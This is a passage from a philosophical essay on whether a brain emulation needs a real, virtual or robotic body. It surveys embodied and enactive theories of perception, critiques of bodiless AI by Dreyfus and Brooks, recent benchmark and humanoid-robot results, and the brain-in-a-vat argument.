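Shapiro rejects the separability thesis, which says that a human-like mind could exist in a body very unlike a human one, such as a snake-like body. Suppose Ruth is looking at a cup with a teapot some way behind it. When she moves her head to the left, both seem to shift to the right, but the cup shifts further because it is nearer. She can use this effect, called parallax, to judge their relative distances. Shapiro argues that the head movement is part of the process of seeing, just as working out an object's shape from its shading is. If he is right, a complete description of how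 Ruth sees must include her body, and a creature with a different body would have a different psychology of vision.

Clark replies that "human vision needs a human body" could mean several things. It is true if it only means that our brains take advantage of how our bodies are built, but he thinks it is false if it means that only a creature with eyes arranged like ours could judge depth as we do. He imagines Flicker, a creature whose single eye darts from side to side across its face. With the right processing, Flicker might judge depth by the same basic method that we use with two eyes. The claim could also mean that depth wouldn't *feel* the same to Flicker, but Shapiro's example doesn't show that.

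I think Clark has the stronger argument, because something can be part of a process without being irreplaceable. Baking powder is part of a scone, but a baker could use another raising agent. Shapiro may be right that head movements are part of how Ruth sees, but that wouldn't mean nothing else could do the same job.

Experiments with robots don't settle whether computation could replace what the body contributes. Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer built robots that had to stay close to large cylinders and avoid small ones. This is hard to learn from raw sensor readings because it depends on a relation between readings rather than on any single one. Most of the successful robots circled the cylinders, which produced a regular pattern that simple neural networks could learn from. Wheeler points out two ways to interpret this. The robot's body may provide an alternative to computation that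 only certain bodies can offer, or its movements may do a job that extra internal processing could have done equally well.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson give another argument for the constitutive contribution claim. They argue that many concepts come from having a particular kind of body. A stationary sphere that floated in a liquid and perceived equally in all directions, they say, would have no concepts of front and back. They think even our concepts of happiness and sadness draw on our experience of up and down. This might matter a lot for an artificial mind that had to learn its concepts from scratch, but it matters less for an emulation of Ruth, who learned hers before anyone scanned her brain.

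On Shapiro's view, an emulation without a body couldn't see as Ruth does, because it would lack part of the process. A virtual body might supply the missing part, since turning a virtual head can produce parallax in a virtual room. A robot body would have to be enough like a human one in the relevant ways. Two cameras on a movable head might be enough for judging depth, but a snake-shaped robot would probably have a different kind of mind.

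### Seeing a straight line

Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan developed a more general theory of how perception involves movement. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, not the production of a picture in the brain. In their view, this exploration counts as seeing because the perceiver has mastered sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensations change when the perceiver moves. For instance, closing your eyes makes the image on the retina go blank but doesn't affect sounds, while turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

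Their example of looking at a horizontal line shows how this works:

1. Ruth looks at the middle of the line. Because her retina is curved, the line's image forms a great arc across the back of her eye. If someone flattened the retina out, this arc would be straight.
2. She looks at a point above the line. The image moves to a different arc, which would be curved on the flattened retina. The pattern of activity in her visual cortex changes as well, from a thick band that tapers at the ends to a thin banana shape with much less information about colour.
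3. She looks back at the line and moves her eyes along it. If the line is long enough, its image stays on exactly the same light-sensitive cells, because each part of a straight line is just like the next. The pattern in her cortex stays the same too.

If seeing required an accurate picture in the brain, the brain would have to correct the distortion in the second step and put the corrected picture somewhere. O'Regan and Noë think this is unnecessary, because Ruth can tell that the line is straight from the way the image distorts when she looks up and from the fact that it stays the same when she looks along the line.

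The distortion in the second step depends on the shape of her retina, but the lack of change in the third step would occur even if her retina were corrugated or her optic nerve scrambled. A robot with flat camera sensors could therefore learn the same rule about moving along a line, but would have to learn a different rule about looking away from it.

Noë concluded from the theory, in a line Clark quotes from Noë's 2004 book, that "To perceive like us, it follows, you must have a body like ours." Noë thinks every difference in sensorimotor contingencies makes some difference to experience, though perhaps a very small one. Clark and Josefa Toribio called this view "sensorimotor chauvinism". Noë answered that creatures with different bodies could still have experiences similar enough to count as visual.

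Block's charge that Noë mistakes causes for constituents fits some of Noë's examples well. When a plane takes off, a passenger can seem to see its nose rise, even though the passenger is tilting with the plane and the view hasn't changed. The balance organs in the inner ear detect the tilt and affect what the passenger sees, but Clark points out that this doesn't show that the body is part of the experience. The example of the line is better, but Clark isn't fully convinced, because a brain might use the rules about eye movements to store the information that a line is straight. The rules would then explain how the brain gets and encodes that information, not what the experience consists in.

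Dreams are another problem, because people can have vivid visual experiences while lying still with their eyes closed. A discussion by O'Regan and Block mentions the reply that being poised to move is enough, even without actual movement. But it isn't clear that someone dreaming or imagining is poised to move in the way that someone really looking at something is. If Ruth can dream of a cup without exploring one, perhaps an emulation with no body could too.

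Supporters of the theory could answer that Ruth's dreams draw on what she learned by looking at real cups. Goldman notes that Noë sometimes describes perception as bodily activity and sometimes as knowledge of how sensations change with movement. Which description we use makes a big difference to the four cases. A bodiless emulation would still have Ruth's knowledge but couldn't use it to explore anything, whereas an emulation with a virtual body could. If the virtual eyes distorted images exactly as Ruth's do, its sensations would change with movement in the same way, so nothing in the theory clearly prevents the emulation from seeing as she does. Most robots would give it experiences less like Ruth's than a good virtual body would, even though robots are in the physical world.

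### Could the world look upside down?

Clark thinks the constitutive claim is most plausible for our experience of space. He asks us to imagine a creature that supposedly sees the world upside down but acts in it flawlessly. It reaches for things without fumbling, plans and carries out difficult climbs, and is never surprised that its movements succeed. He then asks whether we can really imagine that the world looks upside down to it.

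If we can't, then seeing things the right way up may partly consist in being ready to act on them appropriately. It is similarly hard to imagine hearing a noise as coming from the left while having no idea which way to turn or point, or hearing a siren as pulsating while being completely unable to nod or tap along. Clark notes that when people wear goggles that turn the image upside down, their experience returns to normal after a while, which also gives the idea some support.

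The thought experiment isn't decisive. It removes every way an upside-down experience could show up in action, planning or surprise, so naturally we struggle to say what would be upside down about it. Somebody who thinks experiences can differ without any difference in behaviour will say that the creature could still have a hidden upside-down experience. The goggles don't rule this out, because adapting to them might cause the experience to change without being part of the new experience itself.

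Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes less than Noë concludes. The creature needs to be disposed to act, but it needn't be acting, so a person with paralysis can still see things the right way up. It doesn't need any particular kind of body either. The argument is also about direction, orientation and where one seems to be, and a similar argument about the taste of tea would be much harder to construct.

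It is less clear what the argument implies about an emulation with no body. The emulation would have the same pattern of motor commands as Ruth, and would reach for the cup correctly if somebody connected it to suitable arms. If that is enough for a disposition to act, the emulation could experience space as she does. But if only something with arms can have a disposition to reach, the emulation lacks one. Giving it a virtual or robotic body would remove the difficulty.

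### Enactivism and the living body

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They rejected the view that the mind builds internal symbols to represent a world whose features are already fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that the world as a creature experiences it emerges from the interaction of its physiology, its senses and movements, and its surroundings. Enactivists call this "bringing forth" a world. They mean that what the cup is for Ruth depends on what she can do with it and how it matters to her, not that she creates the cup.

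Later enactivists disagree about what kind of body this requires. Autopoietic enactivists think a mind depends on autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing keeps producing and maintaining itself. Sensorimotor enactivists, including O'Regan and Noë, don't give this process a central role, and neither do radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. Radical enactivists also object to describing perception as the use of knowledge, because they think this description is too close to traditional cognitive science.

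So enactivists could disagree about a robot controlled by an emulation of Ruth's brain. A sensorimotor enactivist could accept that it perceives. For an autopoietic enactivist, a robot that runs on a battery and waits for engineers to repair it lacks something essential, and so does a virtual body that only moves and senses. A model of the whole organism would at least include metabolism and repair, but it might only represent something that maintains itself, rather than actually maintain itself. The same question arises for theories that tie consciousness to the regulation of life.

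The philosopher Rupert, in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, doubts that appealing to the body explains consciousness. He focuses on what Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is to explain why physical processes come with any experience.

Rupert argues that none of the three strategies in the literature solves this problem. Some theorists try to build complicated experiences out of simpler bodily ones, as when Lakoff and Johnson explain our understanding of love through the experience of going on a journey. But this doesn't explain why moving through space feels like anything. Others say that unconscious bodily processes shape experience. That might explain why an experience has a certain structure, such as how it unfolds over time, but not why there is an experience at all. Rupert adds that causes needn't share the structure of their effects, just as an explosion doesn't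 look like what set it off.

The remaining strategy is to say that skilled interaction with the world *is* experience. For someone who takes the hard problem seriously, this only adds more facts about causes and functions, the kind that already seemed unable to explain experience. Rupert also thinks some enactivist explanations are circular. If "making sense" of the world just means interacting with it in ways that help a creature stay alive, it is trivial to say that such interactions make sense of the world.

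These are good objections to the claim that adding a body solves the hard problem. They don't show that the body isn't part of the mind, because they apply equally to explanations that mention only the brain. Rupert himself accepts that bodily processes contribute a great deal to the unconscious processing behind intelligent behaviour. He thinks this research should make us less confident in the intuitions that make consciousness seem mysterious.

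### Hormones, gases and circuits

Most of the theories so far are about limbs and sense organs. Stapleton argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that they neglect what goes on inside the body. Interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, may be the basis of a creature's having values and motives of its own. Stapleton also cites a model by Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar in which information from inside the body affects vision from an early stage. The brain quickly guesses what kind of thing is in front of it, then fills in the details using past experience, including how the body felt on similar occasions. If this is right, the appeal of a cup of tea is part of how Ruth sees it from early on, not a reaction that follows.

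But perhaps a model of Ruth's brain could include all this without her organs. Stapleton admits that these examples alone don't rule that out, and so also claims that the fine details of how a body works matter to cognition. Two experiments in evolving artificial systems support this claim.

Tom Smith and colleagues evolved neural networks to control robots that had to find a white triangle and avoid a white square in a black-walled arena. Some of the networks had only the usual connections between units. In the others, called GasNets, units also responded to a modelled gas that spread through the network, as nitric oxide does in the brain. Both kinds could evolve to do the task perfectly, but the GasNets needed fewer generations. They seemed easier to tune to a particular environment. Stapleton takes this to mean that two systems can do the same task equally well and still differ in what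 makes them adaptable.

Adrian Thompson evolved circuits directly on a physical chip with reconfigurable switches. The chip was designed for digital logic, but the evolved circuit exploited the chip's physical quirks. It stopped working properly when Thompson disabled certain cells, even though they weren't connected to the main part of the circuit. Copying only the wiring diagram onto another chip might therefore have produced a circuit that didn't work.

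Stapleton concludes that evolved systems don't divide neatly into a program and the hardware that runs it. If brains and bodies are like Thompson's chip, an emulation that leaves out their chemistry may leave out part of how they think. This challenges the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for brain emulation requires.

However, the gas in the GasNets was simulated, and the networks worked without real nitric oxide. This suggests that an emulation needs more detail rather than living tissue. There is also evidence that different mechanisms can produce the same simple abilities. Wheeler describes how Kyran Dale and Phil Husbands used a simulated mixture of reacting chemicals to control a robot that could follow a falling circle, tell a circle from a diamond and change its behaviour after a signal. Randall Beer had already used neural networks without this chemistry in similar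 experiments. These tasks are very simple, though, so we can learn little from them about which details matter to a human mind.

Stapleton accepts that other materials could in principle work, provided they reproduce the right functions at a much finer level than functionalists usually consider. So a virtual body or robot with limbs but nothing corresponding to Ruth's internal organs would not be enough, though a detailed model of her whole organism might be.

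### Which bodies would be enough?

Whether a theory allows a virtual body depends mostly on whether it treats the body's contribution as a pattern of relations or as a process that only some physical things can carry out. Parallax and the rules of eye movement are patterns that a sufficiently accurate virtual body could reproduce. Extended functionalists can accept virtual bodies for the same reason, and Goldman's theory doesn't require a body outside the brain at all. Stapleton could accept a virtual body that modelled the body's interior in enough detail. Autopoietic enactivists have the strongest reason to reject virtual bodies, because even a realistic one doesn't obviously maintain or produce itself.

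The table shows what each copy of Ruth would lack according to each theory, assuming the emulation of her brain is accurate. Some entries are inferences from the theories, since most of their supporters weren't writing about emulations.

| Theory | No body | Virtual body | Robot | Whole organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodily formats | No bodily formats, but new thoughts may not be about the usual things | Nothing essential | Nothing essential | Nothing essential |
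| Extended functionalism | The parts of her thinking that use her body and surroundings | Nothing, if it supports the same processes | Nothing, if it supports the same processes | Nothing |
| Shapiro's view | The bodily steps in perception | Nothing, if it is enough like a human body | Nothing, if it is enough like a human body | Nothing |
| Sensorimotor theory | The ability to explore and so to perceive new things | Little or nothing, if its senses change with movement as hers do | Some of the character of her experience, if its senses work differently | Nothing, if its senses and movements match hers |
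| Autopoietic enactivism | A body that produces and maintains itself | A body that produces and maintains itself | The same, unless the robot can do this | Possibly the same, if modelling the process isn't enough |
| Proper embodiment | The contribution of her internal organs | The same, unless it models them in detail | The same, unless it has parts that do their work | Possibly nothing, if the model is detailed enough |

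## Can a system be intelligent without a body?

Most of the theories above are about perception, experience or the particular way humans think. Some critics of AI claimed more broadly that a machine without a body could never be generally intelligent. This claim is fairly easy to test because intelligence doesn't have to involve experience, which nobody knows how to detect in a machine. People can check whether a machine has solved a problem, and engineers have now built many problem-solving systems that have no living body.

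### Why critics expected such machines to fail

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence rests largely on bodily skill, whereas AI programs of the time worked with explicit facts and rules. A person reaching for a cup of tea doesn't have to decide that the pattern on the wallpaper is irrelevant, because it never comes to mind. A program with a long list of facts about kitchens needs a rule for picking out the relevant ones, then another rule for when to apply that rule, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and habits already involve them in a situation. He therefore expected programs to struggle wherever nobody could specify in advance what would be relevant, which includes most of everyday life.

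Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, criticized AI researchers for separating thinking from perceiving. They assumed that perception would supply the reasoning program with a description of the world in symbols. In a textbook puzzle about a monkey trying to reach some bananas, for instance, the description mentions boxes, bananas and what is above what. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) pointed out that deciding whether the bananas are rotten might take a different description. He proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which says that an intelligent system must have representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors, not just typed input and output. Because "the world is its own best model," he argued, a robot that can look again whenever it needs to has little use for a stored description.

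Brooks's robot Allen worked in layers. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an obstacle, and moved the robot according to the sum of those forces. Another layer sent it in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensing directly to movement, and together they made the robot look purposeful even though no central program was reasoning about the room.

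Brooks also argued from evolution that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, while people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks considered and rejected the opposite reading of these dates, that symbols are so powerful that engineers should start with them, because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his.

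The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem, which *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him on. The problem is how the meanings of a system's symbols could be the system's own, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads." Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each entry leads only to more characters, never to a horse or a cup. A program that defines its symbols only by other symbols is in the same position.

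Harnad built on Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following instructions. Harnad's criticism applied only to symbolic programs, while Searle's also applied to neural networks, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out. Harnad also thought the problem could be solved. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed that a system should sort the patterns reaching its senses into categories, attach a basic set of symbols to those categories, and combine those symbols to form the rest. A system that had learned "horse" and "stripes" from examples could then learn "zebra" from a description.

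Dreyfus and Brooks gave reasons to expect that a machine trained only on text would fall well short of general intelligence. Harnad's argument doesn't strictly imply that such a machine would fail, because it might use words well even if they meant nothing to it. Some researchers disagreed with Brooks at the time. Oren Etzioni, for example, argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that researchers could instead study agents acting in software environments, such as operating systems and databases.

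### Proofs from machines without bodies

Today's large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and many also learn from images. Most never control a robot. The recent AI achievements listed in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) include computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. They also include a reported formalization in Lean 4 of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Lean 4 is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

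These results are hard to dismiss as clever imitation, because a proof checker accepts only steps that follow by its rules. It doesn't fill in the sense, as a generous reader of a chatbot's conversation might. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. So the physical grounding hypothesis is false as Brooks stated it, unless "intelligent" excludes the ability to make progress on problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for generations. Counting the computer on which an AI agent runs programs as a kind of body wouldn't save the hypothesis, because Brooks said that typed input and output aren't grounded. If a text window were enough of a body, the hypothesis would no longer exclude much.

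The results are less damaging to Dreyfus. Nobody gave these models a list of rules about what is relevant, so their success doesn't vindicate the programs he criticised. But it does count against his view that a sense of relevance has to come from having a body, since the models seem to have learned much of it from text.

Mathematics is also the kind of subject in which a machine without a body should do best, because mathematical objects have no physical properties to sense and don't change while the machine reasons about them.

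### Easy questions about pictures

The models do worse on some tasks that most people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* is a set of 544 questions about such tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues built the set from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and grouped them in fours, each group testing a single ability. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to about 86 per cent.

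An AI judge attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Thinking for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one Google model from high to low, its score under the strict standard fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but by only 3 on vision. People showed the opposite pattern to the models, doing best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning.

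Other tests support this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures made by 24 models and attributed 53 per cent to visual perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferring things the picture didn't show directly. In an example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), four models, including one of OpenAI's, answered that a person was looking at the viewer, although only the head faced forwards and the eyes were turned to the left.

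This is weaker evidence for a link between seeing and bodily skill than it looks, though it is roughly what someone who believes in that link would expect. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 58 per cent of the questions came with pictures, so a 73 per cent share of the errors isn't wildly out of proportion. Under the strict standard, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also scored slightly higher on vision (90 per cent) than on reasoning and language (89 per cent). Like the other models, it had no body. A sensorimotor theorist might add that a model can't explore a still picture as Ruth explores a room, but the people in the study could explore the pictures only by moving their eyes.

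### Robots in strangers' homes

Brooks's claim that moving around is harder than it looks has held up better. In September 2026, Brett Adcock (2026), the founder of the robotics company Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put humanoid robots to work in them without any new training. The robots had to tidy toys, make a bed and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56 per cent), according to the Chinese outlet 爱范儿 in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reported that they made the bed 67 per cent of the time but tidied the toys only 40 per cent.

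The scoring was strict. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, got no credit for finishing part of a task, and failed if a person had to step in for safety even once. But Figure had trained the robots on these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new, and the company designed and ran the test itself.

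Robots also do much worse on new tasks. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) describes a robot-control system that succeeded at 80.8 per cent of simple household tasks of kinds it had trained on, but only 30.6 per cent of unfamiliar tasks with several steps.

Commercial services still depend on people. Maxam (2026) reported in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that San Franciscans can apply to have humanoid robots clean their homes for $30 an hour, but a person operates each robot remotely with help from AI. Even in warehouses, which are more orderly than homes, the logistics company GXO's plan to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

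Brooks remains unimpressed by humanoids. In mid-2026, before Figure's test, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter. He complained that the "homes" in demonstrations were movie sets. Figure's use of real homes answers part of this complaint, but a robot that fails nearly half its attempts at three rehearsed chores is still far from what he described.

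Although Brooks was right about which abilities are hard to build, engineers did not have to build them in the order he expected. He thought reasoning would come fairly easily once machines could cope with the physical world, but machines learned to prove theorems before they could reliably put away toys.

### Could something think without ever having sensed?

Success at mathematics might not persuade a critic that a machine thinks. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) examines an argument that many critics of language models accept in some form: genuine thought requires sensing, and language models can't sense, so they don't genuinely think. Chalmers counts awareness of one's own body as a kind of sensing, so his reply to this argument also applies to the view that all thought is grounded in the body.

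Chalmers disputes the premise that anything that thinks must have been able to sense at some time. A single possible exception would refute it, so he asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something similar, a man created fully grown and floating in space, with his sight covered and his limbs held apart so that they can't feel one another. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. But the floating man has senses, even if he isn't using them, so Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no inputs at all that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

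We can conceive of this system without any obvious contradiction, which Chalmers takes as a reason to believe it is possible unless something defeats the inference. Scientists might discover, for example, that thinking has a hidden essence that involves the senses. Chalmers considers several theories that could supply such an essence, including the embodied and enactive theories of mind, and answers each in much the same way. Some thinking plausibly depends on sensory experience, the thinker's surroundings, or bodily action. But pure thinkers are impossible only if *all* thinking does, and there is much less evidence for that. Ruth's concept of red may well depend on having seen red things, but it is hard to see why her concept of two would depend on sensory experience.

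Not everyone accepts that what we can conceive of is usually possible. A critic might also say that we are only imagining a system that does something superficially similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that schminking would be as good as thinking in many ways. This seems right for intelligence, at least, because a proof is valid whether it was produced by thinking or schminking.

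A pure thinker would have a rather limited mental life. It couldn't fully understand "red", "loud" or "painful", or what walking is like. It couldn't think "this cup", because it couldn't perceive the cup, and it couldn't think about Barack Obama, only about whoever fitted some description. Giving it language would remove some of these limits. If it received enough sentences about Obama, it could think about him, because his name would be causally connected to him through the people who wrote about him, but it still wouldn't fully understand "red". Chalmers claims that language models' lack of senses is no reason to deny that they think, but he doesn't claim that they do think.

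An emulation of Ruth with no body would be better off than a pure thinker because it would have her concepts and her ability to picture things, but it might never have sensed anything itself. In a note, Chalmers mentions the philosopher Peter Unger's case of a being that comes into existence exactly like someone who has lost their senses. If Unger's being can think, then its thinking depends on the imagery and other abilities it has now, not on whether it once had working eyes, and the same would be true of the emulation.

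### Borrowed meanings

An enactivist could accept the chain of causes from Obama to the model and still object that the model has no meanings of its own, since nothing that happens is good or bad for it. On this view, "water" means something in a model's output only because the model learned from text written by people who drink, wash and swim. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) similarly requires that an artificial agent's meanings not depend on human interpretation. It concludes that none of the solutions proposed by then, many of which combined symbols with neural networks, really explained how a symbol can be about something.

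The reply is right about where the meanings came from. Figure's robots depend on people with bodies in a similar way. The same kind of robot, with the same training on the three chores, succeeded only 9 per cent of the time when its control system hadn't first learned from a large dataset on human behaviour.

But people inherit meanings too. Ruth can think about Descartes only because other people wrote about him. An enactivist would answer that Ruth began with some meanings of her own, such as what water is to someone thirsty, and that language builds on these. This is a real difference between Ruth and a language model, but it has more to do with whether anything matters to the model than with whether the model can solve problems. It also doesn't explain away a new proof produced by a model, because the embodied writers had no such proof to pass on.

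### Why intelligence says little about experience

The success of language models does not affect most claims about how humans think. A calculator adds without fingers, but a child who counts on her fingers may still be using them to think. Shapiro could be right that Ruth's head movements are part of how she sees, even if a machine can judge depth in a photograph without moving.

It also does not show whether a model of a brain would be conscious. The view that consciousness requires a living body does not imply that machines would be bad at mathematics, so their success at it is not evidence against that view. Ruth is conscious but cannot prove anything about prime numbers. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, similarly thought the design of Brooks's robots was promising for intelligent agents but not for conscious ones. Chalmers supposes that his pure thinkers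 would be conscious, but he notes that they would be possible even if all conscious experience were sensory, as long as something can think without being conscious.

Language models are also a poor guide to brain emulations. An emulation must reproduce the steps a brain goes through, while a language model is trained only to produce the right text. If language models weren't conscious, the reason might be that they are organised differently from brains, which wouldn't be true of an emulation. If they were conscious, that would weaken the claim that consciousness requires a living body, but it wouldn't show whether an emulation preserved Ruth's experiences.

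### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, objected that this leaves out the abilities that people share with other animals. They proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour can't be distinguished from a living animal's. Each species has its own version, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

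Zador and colleagues suggested building artificial animals, starting with worms and moving on to flies, fish, rodents and primates. An artificial worm would need to move towards food and away from threats. Later animals would have to combine sight with smell, find their way back to places they had been, and weigh rewards against dangers. Researchers could compare each one with recordings of real animals, and use simulated bodies with realistic skeletons, muscles and tendons before building any robots.

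The plan shares Brooks's assumption about evolution. Zador and colleagues thought that most of the work of building general AI was matching the perception and movement of animals, and that getting from there to human intelligence would take much less. Language models have since made great progress without first matching those abilities. But the test still measures the ability to act in the physical world without supervision, which a mathematics problem doesn't. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador points out that even the simplest animals live for years without supervision, finding their own way and their own food. The cleaning robots in San Francisco can't yet work for an afternoon without a human operator.

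To pass the embodied Turing test, a machine must behave like the animal it is compared with, so one that built far better dams than any beaver would fail. Its body can be simulated. In the terms used for copies of Ruth, the machine needs only a good simulation of the animal's behaviour, not an emulation of its brain. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, which also requires a model's internal representations to match a brain's as closely as one individual's match another's. A perfect emulation of Ruth's brain with no body might meet the requirement for internal representations, but it couldn't attempt the embodied Turing test without a real or virtual body.

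## Would a brain in a vat need a substitute body?

Suppose surgeons removed Ruth's brain, floated it in a vat of nutrients and wired its nerve endings to a computer that sent in the same electrical signals her body used to send. People who hold the brainbound view often use this story to argue that the body is inessential, because Ruth's experiences would seem to continue as before. They rarely explain how the vat works. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) try to work out what it would have to do, and conclude that anyone who built a good enough vat would have built a body. Thompson and Cosmelli use a shorter version of the argument in their reply to Block.

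In this argument, engineers building the vat first have to keep the brain alive, then support the activity it generates by itself, and finally give it signals that fit its own movements.

### Keeping the brain alive

The brain needs a fluid to float in, and the fluid needs constant renewal because it carries away waste. The brain also needs blood or a good substitute. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Even a brief dip in its blood supply has noticeable effects, such as dizziness when someone stands up too fast.

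The vat would have to adjust blood flow region by region, because when neurons in one part of a living brain become more active, the vessels there deliver more blood. The physiologists Roy and Sherrington proposed in 1890 that the brain had an automatic mechanism for this, and functional MRI now relies on it. Active neurons release substances that act on nearby vessels, and so do astrocytes, support cells in contact with both. Artificial vessels would have to respond to these substances in the right places, and Cosmelli and Thompson think such vessels would probably end up as sophisticated as natural ones.

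Glucose is a similar problem. Astrocytes take it from the blood when nearby neurons are active, but the brain can also raise the amount in the blood. It signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline, while the pancreas releases less insulin and muscle and fat absorb less glucose. A vat has no pancreas or adrenal glands, so it would need other parts to do their work. The brain also regulates its salts and water through similar loops, many of which run through other organs.

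A technician couldn't manage all this by watching the brain and adjusting dials, because the brain's needs change from instant to instant with its activity. The vat has to respond automatically while taking in energy and maintaining its own parts, which already makes it more like the inside of an animal than a jar.

### Activity the brain starts by itself

Most brain activity is spontaneous, although the brain is usually described as waiting for input and then reacting. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an estimate that dealing with the demands of the environment takes no more than 1 per cent of the brain's energy. They also cite scanning studies that found regions that are active while people rest and become less active when they start a task. Some of these regions receive information about the body's internal state, which fits the hypothesis that a resting brain is monitoring its body.

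Ruth's brain controls her body as well as monitoring it. It affects her heart rate and hormones, which in turn affect her brain. So the brain has to regulate the vat as well as being regulated by it, or the brain's activity will drift out of the range in which it can work.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks this loop is the basis of our feeling of being someone. On his theory, structures from the brainstem up to parts of the cortex continuously map the body and keep its condition within safe limits. A minimal sense of self comes from this process. Jaak Panksepp proposed a related theory centred on part of the midbrain where emotional signals meet maps used for movement. If either theory is right, a brain needs something to map and regulate before it can be conscious in the ordinary way. But neither theory is established, so this step is less certain than the physiology of blood flow.

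Damasio applied his theory to the vat in *Descartes' Error*, which Thompson and Cosmelli quote. He thought a brain might have some mind if someone fed realistic signals into its severed nerves. But in his view, doing this would create a "body surrogate" and so confirm that a normal mind needs the kinds of inputs a body provides. He also doubted that the signals would be realistic enough. When Ruth hears bad news, her brain speeds up her heart and tightens her stomach, and signals about these changes return to her brain. A computer would have to produce the right changes for every such reaction.

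Shapiro objected that if the vat can reproduce the inputs exactly, the brain should work normally and have a normal mind. He added that if the vat can't do this, Damasio is rejecting the thought experiment rather than telling us its result.

Thompson and Cosmelli reply on Damasio's behalf that the same inputs don't guarantee the same brain states. The brain is so sensitive to small differences that an input only partly determines what it does next, which also depends on the state it was already in. Most of its inputs also result from its own earlier activity. So a slight difference between the brain in the vat and the brain in the body would soon lead to different activity, which would require different inputs. They think an exact match is probably impossible in a world with random noise.

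This is a good reason to doubt that two brains could stay synchronized, but relying on it comes close to accepting Shapiro's second alternative. It also isn't clear why an exact match should matter. If Ruth had slept badly last night, her brain would be in a different state today and would get different inputs, but she would still be conscious. For creature consciousness, the vat may only have to keep her brain within its normal range. Thompson and Cosmelli accept that it is an open question whether a brain with less accurate inputs could be conscious.

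### Signals that follow its movements

So far the vat might support a conscious brain, but not one that seems to see a cup of tea. To create that experience, a device has to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in the pattern that light from the cup would produce. When the brain commands the eyes to move left, the whole pattern has to shift at the right moment and by the right amount. Dennett argued that no computer could calculate all this fast enough. Engineers could not store the answers in advance either, because the number of possible movements grows far too quickly.

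The body's outer parts also do more than pass signals along. Cosmelli and Thompson describe experiments in which Thomas Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues let infant ferrets hear sounds as if through adult ears. The results suggested that changes in how the young auditory cortex represents the location of sounds come entirely from changes in the ears and other non-neural structures. In another study, Vladimir Brezina and colleagues modelled the muscles that a sea slug uses to feed. The commands from its neurons varied randomly, while the muscles responded slowly and in ways that depended on their recent activity. The slug fed well only because of how the commands and muscles worked together, so a device that treated the muscles as passive machinery would get the feeding wrong.

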